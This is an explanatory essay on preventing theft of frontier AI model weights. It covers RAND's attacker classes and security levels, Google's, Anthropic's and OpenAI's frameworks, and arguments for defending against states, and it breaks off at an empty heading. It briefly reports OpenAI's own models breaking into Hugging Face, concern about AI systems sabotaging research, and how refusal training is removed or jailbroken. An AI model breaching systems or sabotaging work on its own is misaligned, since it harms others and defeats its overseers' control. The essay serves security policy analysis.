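# Keeping AI Model Weights from Criminals and Terrorists, and from Rival States: Two Security Goals

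## What weight theft is, who might attempt it, and what defenders want to prevent

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of the American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. He also asked what security the companies had in place against such theft. According to Alexandra Alper's report for Reuters, Khanna wrote that a hostile non-state actor who stole an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing them.

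US senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask how many Chinese nationals each employed, how many of those had privileged access to weights, and whether the company would tell the US government if it suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied the weights. The Office of Sen. Banks (2026) published the letters on 30 April.

Khanna's two fears correspond to two goals a defender may have. The misuse goal is to keep weights from non-state actors who would use them to cause large-scale harm. The denial goal is to keep weights from rival states, so that theft does not erase or reverse a lead in AI. Both goals apply above all to frontier models, which are at least as capable as any that existed when they were developed. People who work on AI security disagree about whether the two goals require the same amount of protection.

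### What a copy gives its holder

During training, a developer's computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model has to obtain all of those inputs again. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and running the model cost an estimated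 half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024.

A frontier model's weights are also a single digital object that fills terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data past a defender who can watch for it. The know-how behind a model is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a valuable technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

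Customers of a commercial AI service send text to the developer's computers and get text back, but they never hold the model's weights. The developer can therefore control how the model is used by training it to refuse some requests, monitoring traffic for abuse, and closing accounts. A thief who runs a copy on other machines escapes the monitoring and account bans, which depend on the developer's service. The copy still refuses some requests, because the refusal training shaped the weights, but the refusals are easy to remove. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, researchers have shown that further training on relatively few examples removes such safeguards and leaves the model's capabilities intact. The thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to others, and the developer could not recall it.

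This puts the thief in much the same position as a user of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Theft is worse than open release, though, because closed models are on average more capable, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and because a stolen model might have none of the precautions that developers take before publishing weights on purpose. For example, developers can choose the training data so that later harmful training works less well.

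Several incidents that people mention alongside weight theft did not involve stolen weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI systems to carry out a largely autonomous cyberattack. Because the group was misusing a service that ran on Anthropic's systems, the company had a chance to notice its requests and cut them off, which would have been impossible if the group had been running stolen weights. In another case, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through an outside vendor's systems. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, lawmakers called the incident "not model-weight theft" but took it as a sign that such models become targets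 as soon as their capabilities are known. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also copies capability without taking the weights. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies did this through 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however. Nevo and colleagues count at least one leak, and arguably two, in which the developer permanently lost control of a leading model of the day, and they cite press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The lack of public theft cases is weak evidence about what intelligence services have done. Many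 of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of protection

Most of the argument over the two goals uses terms that Nevo and colleagues developed with some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, money, time and prior access that the attackers have. They also define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection a system needs against attacks in the class with the same number.

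| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position and typical cases | Matching level and its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access. Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random | SL1: likely to stop amateurs |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access. Individual professionals, or able groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
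| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources and significant access. Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications. Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations |
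| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades. The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. An untargeted attack by a capable criminal group is an OC2 operation, but an attack that matters more to the same group is OC3. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. Planning for OC5 therefore means assuming that a leading power would rank the theft of these particular weights among its highest intelligence priorities.

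From OC3 to OC5, the attacker's budget rises a thousandfold and the labour grows from a few person-years to thousands. These figures understate what states can bring to an attack, because a state that has already paid for its tools and network access spends comparatively little to use them again. Nevo and colleagues group outside gangs with insiders in OC3 because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

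To decide which protections belong at which level, the study lists 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to military takeover. Experts estimated how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 security. The study introduces protections against a route at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Some of the routes that sound most like espionage are also open to criminals. Bribery and finding a single zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it) both score 4 for OC3. Having a ready supply of zero-days is harder, scoring 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Planting a spy among the job candidates scores 1, 3 and 5 for the same classes, and an armed break-in scores 1, 2 and 4.

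It is unclear exactly how many routes are open only to states. The study's summary gives about a dozen, its main text gives eight, and its table of scores shows at least nine. Each score also refers to a single operation, so if many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than any one score indicates.

Each level is a goal, and for each one Nevo and colleagues also describe a benchmark system, a list of the measures they estimate to be the minimum for a system at that level. Each list builds on the one before. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and requires staff to work with the weights only through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the storage system, and SL5 cuts that storage off from outside networks. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

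RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the classes and levels, repeat the caveat in 2026. Installing everything on the SL3 list does not prove that a company could stop a criminal syndicate, and a company that leaves out some items may achieve the same protection by other means. Experts disagreed about what the lists for the upper levels should contain. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definition of SL5 is correspondingly weaker, using "could plausibly be claimed" where the lower levels use "can likely", and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

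### Three outcomes a defender may fear

Khanna's sentence associates theft by non-state actors with danger to humanity, and theft by China with the loss of a lead. A defender may also fear a third outcome, in which one of these thieves causes much of the harm that the sentence associates with the other.

Suppose a terrorist group obtains a copy of a model, trains away the refusals and uses it to plan the release of a pathogen. This is mass harm by a non-state group, and the damage is measured in lives lost. The group has no AI programme of its own and no interest in who leads the field. Keeping the weights secret helps only while the group has no other way to get an equally capable model. Nevo and colleagues remark that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies of it has no value. This is also largely true once somebody else has published a model of similar ability.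 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

State weaponization is a rival government's use of a stolen model in cyber, military, intelligence or weapons work, whether or not the theft changes who leads in AI. In June 2026, a speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* described Chinese state hackers, of the kind already inside American power and water systems, acquiring a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than any human team. Such a theft by an intelligence service could lead to physical harm, as a terrorist's could. Keeping the model secret gives companies time to repair their systems. Its developer had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so that they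 could fix their flaws before an adversary found them, and a theft in those months would do more damage than the same theft a year later. North Korea, which allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations by the estimates that Nevo and colleagues cite, could also use a stolen model in this way while remaining far from the frontier of AI.

If a Chinese developer received the weights of the newest American model, it could start from the American position without having paid for the training. The United States would then lose its advantage even if the copy were used only for office work and never for an attack. Only a state with a serious AI industry, or a company close to such a state, would gain much from this kind of theft, and the gain would fade as the thief's own models caught up with the stolen one. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told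 Khanna's committee in April 2026 that observers generally put China's frontier models about seven months behind America's. On that estimate, keeping any one model secret protects the lead for about seven months. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage, which would require either a much longer lead than Mahmood describes or a theft that gives away more than a single model's worth of progress.

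State weaponization doesn't fit neatly under either goal. The misuse goal, as defined above, covers only non-state actors, and the denial goal concerns the lead over rival states. A defender who cares only about preventing deaths may still want to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service.

### The question

RAND's table lists well-resourced terrorist organisations under OC3, and a great power determined to steal frontier weights would belong under OC5. On a simple reading, this suggests that the misuse goal requires only about SL3, while the denial goal requires SL5.

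Nevo and colleagues do not match these goals to security levels. In their account, the levels do not prescribe how much security a model should have. That depends on what the model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. Other people infer which level each goal needs, and they could be right about one goal and wrong about the other. The misuse goal would need more than SL3 if terrorists or criminals could hire attackers of a higher class, or could get the weights from a state that had stolen them. The denial goal would need only SL4 if rival states pursued the weights through their ordinary operations and saved their greatest efforts for something else.

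Each class of attacker has the capabilities of the classes below it, so a system that reached SL5 would serve both goals. Developers have to choose between the goals if they cannot reach SL5, or can reach it for only some of their models. Governments face the same choice when they decide what to require of those developers.

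## The case for matching protection to the likely misuser

A developer that cannot bring every model to SL5 needs a rule for how much protection each one gets. Under tiered security, the developer asks who could do serious harm with a stolen copy, then protects the weights from thieves that capable. If a model's worst use is to help a chemistry graduate produce a known nerve agent, the developer guards it against theft by someone with that person's abilities. It saves the most expensive protection for models that would make a strong team or a state much more dangerous.

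The main argument for this rule is that the people a dangerous model helps most are usually poorly equipped to steal it. A beginner gains a great deal from patient expert instruction but lacks the money, staff and experience that theft takes. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a model that can teach a known method adds little to its abilities. And a group with OC3 resources that wanted a known chemical weapon could spend its money on chemists and equipment instead of on a break-in that might fail.

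The extra danger from a group stealing the weights depends on its chance of getting them and on how much a copy would raise its chance of carrying out an attack. With known weapons, a copy might help a lone amateur a lot, but the amateur has almost no chance of getting one even under modest security. An intelligence service might well get a copy but would gain almost nothing from it. The main concern is groups that are strong enough to steal the model but still weak enough to need it, so tiered security is set high enough to stop them. Stronger security would mostly stop thieves who could have made the weapon anyway. This reasoning doesn't cover the denial goal, because a state that doesn't need help making weapons may still want the model to catch up in AI.

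Stronger protection also costs money and slows research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated that protection against non-state thieves would require roughly 5 to 10% of the company's employees, counting security-adjacent work. Anthropic's web page tracking changes to that policy (2026) lists controls on researchers that the company planned in October 2024. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to justify the request, get another employee's approval and confirm it on a hardware device, and the access would be temporary.

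OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of the burden safeguards can place on frontier developers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow the release of models. Both statements mainly concern what models might do by themselves, so a developer can't use them to tell how much research it would give up by moving from one RAND security level to the next.

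### Google's five thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) applies the argument from the misuser's limited resources most directly. It sets five "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could heighten the risk of severe harm, and recommends a security level for each. The framework adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of concrete measures.

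For the three misuse thresholds, Google recommends 2+, a security level it defined itself. Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and test attacks that imitate a well-resourced adversary.

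A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google reasons that a leak of the weights could do great damage because defences against some of these threats are difficult to build. It recommends security no higher than 2+ because the actors who would gain most are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of OC3 groups". Exfiltration here means getting the weights out of Google's systems.

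This conclusion depends on how Google drew the threshold. The threshold covers only actors of low to medium means, so Google has no separate row for a model that could help a strong team design a new pathogen. Google's reasoning also doesn't fully fit its recommendation. If only weak actors mattered, SL2 would be enough, since RAND intends it for professional but opportunistic attackers, and Google recommended level 2 before April 2026. In its change log, Google describes the move to 2+ as protection against non-state actors and insiders. The stronger of these attackers belong to OC3, so Google has moved part of the way towards SL3 while still arguing that the misusers it has in mind are unlikely to be OC3 attackers.

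For cyberattack, Google's recommendation does not depend on the misuser being weak, since it accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks. It still recommends level 2+, because defenders could respond to a theft by automating their own work and society could adapt. Higher levels would hinder innovation and are, in its view, "likely not warranted". This argument is weaker than the one about weapons, because it relies on defenders catching up before the thief does much damage, and they may not know that a theft has happened. It also means accepting some risk that states will weaponize the model.

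The third misuse threshold covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google expects this harm to build up more slowly and thinks social defences could work against it, so it again recommends 2+. It also treats the harm to innovation as a reason not to go higher. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

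Google recommends more when a model speeds up AI research itself:

- **Level 3 for accelerated research.** A model reaches this threshold when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A thief with unrestricted access could move on to more powerful models and to other dangerous capabilities, with effects that might last a long time. Google stops short of level 4 because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's way of working, so that the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.
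- **Level 4 for automated research.** A model reaches this threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at approximately comparable cost. An actor with enough computing power could then go far beyond the other thresholds in a short time, which might be catastrophic if nobody could defend against the result. Here Google accepts that the protection may slow innovation substantially.

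The rule of matching protection to the likely misuser still holds for automated research, but here the misuser is an actor with a great deal of computing power, who can also afford better hackers. Google justifies level 4 protection by the danger to society and doesn't mention protecting an American lead.

The levels are Google's recommendations for the whole field, and it considers them of limited social use unless every frontier developer applies them. Google may accept lower security for one of its own models if the protection matches what others give to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

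### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the policy that replaced it

Until 2026, Anthropic defined its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its 2025 policy required the ASL-3 security standard for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard was meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

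Anthropic left out these stronger attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This adds to Google's argument that those who need the model cannot steal it. Anthropic's policy accepted a low tier only as long as tests kept showing that strong attackers had little to gain. If a model came to substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, whose security requirements it intended to protect against state-level thieves.

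Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the protection ASL-3 required against insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover an employee with the right permissions who decided to steal a model without any foreign service involved. RAND puts insiders with significant access in OC3, so ASL-3 required less than SL3 on this point. It also required less than Google's later 2+.

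The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. For weapons, Anthropic expected the danger to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's refusals, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. With these models, Anthropic mainly feared sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

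The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable if a thief keeps the copy private. If the thief published it, anyone with suitable machines could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could not patch that copy as it can patch a jailbreak. One disloyal employee would then matter more than one would infer from Anthropic's count of potential thieves.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Its reason is that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

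The industry-wide recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons is close to the old ASL-3 idea. A developer should make a strong argument that the theft of its weights will not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. It plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting the recommendation, but does not guarantee this.

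Anthropic recommends far stronger security for models that could help create novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to design and deploy a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. A developer should be able to argue that even a group like this would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights, which would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers, excluding any who follow a credible version of the same safety rules.

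Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of possible uses, study the most worrying paths to such weapons, and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. It recommends state-grade security to the industry, but the minimum in its own plan is ASL-3, a standard it wrote with non-state attackers in mind.

Automated research has a similar gap. Anthropic applies this threshold when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The industry-wide recommendation is again roughly SL4, but this time it explicitly takes account of users backed by top-tier states. It also extends to malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself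 promises to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, search them for threats, and pursue "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026, though this does not mean it has such protection in place.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that SL4 is now an industry-wide recommendation but that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection. Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model at the automated-research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or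 until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

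OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI describes the resulting danger as more frequent terrorism by non-state actors. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

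All three require the same High standard of security controls, and the threshold tables don't include RAND levels, so it is hard to tell which attackers OpenAI expects to keep out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written partly to meet Californian and European law, lists protections for unreleased weights such as encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging. A company could use these against almost any kind of attacker.

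A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI sets no security level for such models, but it commits to halt their further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

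OpenAI reached this threshold in 2026. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to be Critical in cybersecurity and acknowledged the need for stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and a July incident in which the company's own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

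The measures OpenAI describes mostly address the danger of a model acting on its own. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning for risky actions wherever the model works as an agent, and it promised recommended security controls to outside testers. By November, it had also disconnected its frontier training clusters from the internet. It did this to contain the models, but the disconnection would also make it harder for outsiders to steal weights from those clusters.

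### The three companies compared

The table shows the security each company pairs with a given capability. Google's column and the first Anthropic column list recommendations for the whole field, and the last two columns list what a company plans or requires for itself.

| Capability | Google, for the field | Anthropic, for the industry | Anthropic, own plan | OpenAI, own requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
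| Helping novices or modestly resourced groups with known weapons | Level 2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 protections or better | High security controls |
| Helping strong teams with novel biological or chemical weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3, for more uses | Critical: halt until standards exist |
| Cyberattack | Level 2+ | No threshold | No threshold | High controls; at Critical, halt until standards exist |
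| Manipulation | Level 2+ (exploratory) | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Accelerating AI research | Level 3 | Roughly SL4 if progress doubles | Security research and internal logging | High security controls |
| Automating AI research | Level 4 | Roughly SL4 | Security research and internal logging | Critical: halt until standards exist |

OpenAI has no row for manipulation because it handles persuasion outside the framework, for instance by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns.

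On known weapons, Google and Anthropic both hold that a developer can meet the misuse goal without planning for a determined state, and they justify this by who would use the model. They differ on cyberattack, where Google keeps its recommendation at level 2+ and Anthropic sets no threshold. OpenAI would stop development of a model sufficiently capable of cyberattack until it had a new security standard. On accelerated research, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 once progress doubles, while Google recommends level 3 for a "substantial" acceleration, which it does not define in numbers.

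Anthropic's row on novel weapons matters most to whether the misuse goal needs only moderate protection. RAND intends SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers, and Anthropic justifies roughly that level by the deaths a new weapon could cause, without appealing to a technological lead. Some of the teams it has in mind may work for governments, since the row does not limit them to non-state groups and the comparable threshold in the 2025 policy concerned state programmes. But a private group with the money and scientists Anthropic describes would also meet the definition. Matching protection to the likely misuser therefore justifies modest security for a model that helps beginners, but much stronger security once a model helps well-funded experts.

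How much stronger the protection should be depends on whether a group that is good at science is also good at theft. The group in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars to spend, more than the $1 million of RAND's OC3 operations, and its budget may approach the $10 million of OC4. However, that money has to pay for laboratories as well as hacking, and talented biologists do not necessarily know how to break into a data centre. If such teams cannot acquire hacking skills, SL4 is more than the misuse goal requires for novel weapons. If they can buy those skills from others, perhaps the less capable groups in the table's top row can too, and protection against opportunistic theft would then be too weak for known weapons as well.

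## The case for defending against top intelligence services under both goals

Tiered security assumes that a thief capable of beating the defences has little use for a model whose main danger is the help it gives beginners. Some writers on AI security worry more about what happens after such a thief has the weights. They think the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model should defend it against the best intelligence services, whether the main concern is terrorists or a foreign government.

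Jeffrey Ladish's conference talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) set out most of the steps in the argument. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team and by then directed Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He and Lennart Heim had already warned in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that advanced state hackers would probably target any organisation developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Later in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented the most alarming version of the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

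### States as the likeliest thieves

A thief gains most by stealing a model before its developer releases it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, singles out the systems that companies test and use internally. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a rival that waits for the public release before stealing a model stays months behind. Unlike a criminal gang, China has an AI industry that could use a stolen model. It could also distil the model into smaller and cheaper ones, which would partly make up for the chips that American export controls deny it.

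States have also stolen things that their owners badly wanted to keep. Ladish's main example is the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. They also took 22 million personnel records from the US government. American diplomats missing from those records were probably CIA officers, so the theft exposed even people whose files the hackers never saw.

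Ladish concludes that the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so takes enough resources that they must choose among targets. The argument for defending against them therefore depends on how high they rank AI companies. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world, although he thought in 2024 that China had not yet recognized its importance. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, has since written that whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times", according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Aschenbrenner had cited the engineer's arrest as a sign of how little skill such a theft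 took, because the engineer had pasted Google's code into a note-taking application, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them.

This is good evidence that China wants American AI technology, but weaker evidence that it ranks weight theft among its few highest-priority operations, which is what RAND's OC5 class describes. The Google engineer was an insider who took documents, and an SL3 insider-threat programme should be able to catch someone like him. Criminals can also do more than people making this argument sometimes imply. Lapsus$, which Ladish describes as mostly teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and confidential data from Nvidia by tricking people, without using any zero-days. But if a developer does keep out groups like Lapsus$, the main thieves left are states.

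### What a theft sets loose

A company that finds an intruder in its network can change its passwords and rebuild its machines, but it can't make copied weights stop working. Because one successful theft is enough, its defences have to hold for as long as the model is dangerous.

The company may also never learn that its weights have been stolen. Ladish compared leaked lists of targets of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, with publicly disclosed attacks, and found that most of the targets had never disclosed one. This doesn't quite show that the attacks went undetected, because some victims may have noticed and kept quiet. Ladish nevertheless expected in 2024 that states had already stolen weights from AI companies. If he is right that victims often fail to detect such attacks, the lack of any confirmed theft is not reassuring, but it also leaves him without direct evidence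 for his claim.

The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. Ladish's group did this to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for only a few hundred dollars. Ladish worries even more about precautions that depend on whoever runs the model. OpenAI planned at the time to have human-level AI systems do research on making AI safe. Ladish pointed out that the same systems could also do research on making AI more powerful, so the plan relied on their operator being careful. He expects a government willing to steal a model to be less careful than the developer, because it is probably under pressure to catch up.

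Stolen weights may also pass from the first thief to someone else. This onward transfer could happen through a gift to an ally, a sale, a leak or a second theft. Aschenbrenner feared that any new weapons of mass destruction that a highly advanced AI invented would spread to dozens of rogue states.

### Why they reject the split between the goals

If weights can spread this way, a terrorist group can wait for a state to steal them instead of breaching the developer's security itself. A developer that stops every criminal but no intelligence service has then closed only one of two routes to the same harm.

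A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a non-state group has a 20% chance of stealing a model directly. A state has a 50% chance of stealing it, and a copy in the state's hands has a 10% chance of reaching the group. If the two routes are independent, the group has a 24% chance of getting the weights. Better protection against criminals might cut the direct route to 1%, lowering the total to about 6%. Most of the remaining risk comes through the state, and further spending against criminals would not reduce that part. But if a stolen copy had only a 1% chance of reaching the group, the total would be about 1.5%, mostly from direct theft, and tiered security would look sensible again.

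The result depends mainly on how well the thief guards its copy. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a staff member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the leading cyber powers don't want terrorists to have such models either, so they might use a stolen model themselves and protect it from their own enemies. On this view, tiered security is worthwhile because it keeps out weaker thieves, even if the strongest can still get in.

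Another reason to reject the split between the two goals is that a state such as North Korea could do the damage itself, without passing the stolen model on. Aschenbrenner names "a terrorist or rogue state" together as the bad actors who might steal a model and get around its safety measures.

Aschenbrenner also believes that the denial goal serves safety. American developers with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making a dangerous system safe, but he expects both sides to skip precautions if the lead is only one or two months. A theft that shortened the lead this much could therefore cause a catastrophe even if the thief never attacked anyone. This part of the argument works only if the leader would use the time for safety.

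### Why the work has to start before the threshold

Raising security only once a model crosses a threshold is too late if the new protection takes longer to build than the next model. Arnold (2025) notes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI capabilities advance within months.

RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would require investments "starting today" if AI systems improved rapidly. Ladish concluded from RAND's work that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, they would double fifteen times in five years.

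Much of the delay comes from things that a company can't speed up with money:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers need years to add security features to AI processors. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn that buyers have to influence the design while the manufacturer is still working on it.
- **Supply chains.** Gladstone AI, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), estimates that moving the production of critical components to the United States will take years.
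- **Software.** Frontier developers rely on a huge number of outside programs. A company could write its own replacements, but the Apollo Research essay notes that new internal tools have had few users to find their flaws, so at first they may be easier to attack.
- **Staff.** Researchers used to discussing their work freely have to stop, and they will look for ways around rules that keep them from doing their jobs.

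A developer that starts late on security faces the dilemma Aschenbrenner described. It can carry on with a model it can't protect, or wait for security to catch up and risk losing its lead. OpenAI came close to this position with Astra, for which it had no Critical security standard ready.

The forecasts behind the argument have held up fairly well. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, discussed its 2023 interim report in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* and said that models might plausibly matter to national security within two years. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. Estimates of how long the security work will take are less certain because nobody has yet built an SL5 system for frontier AI. Ladish and the Apollo Research essay both suggest that AI might shorten the work by finding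 and repairing flaws.

### Aschenbrenner's locked-down laboratories

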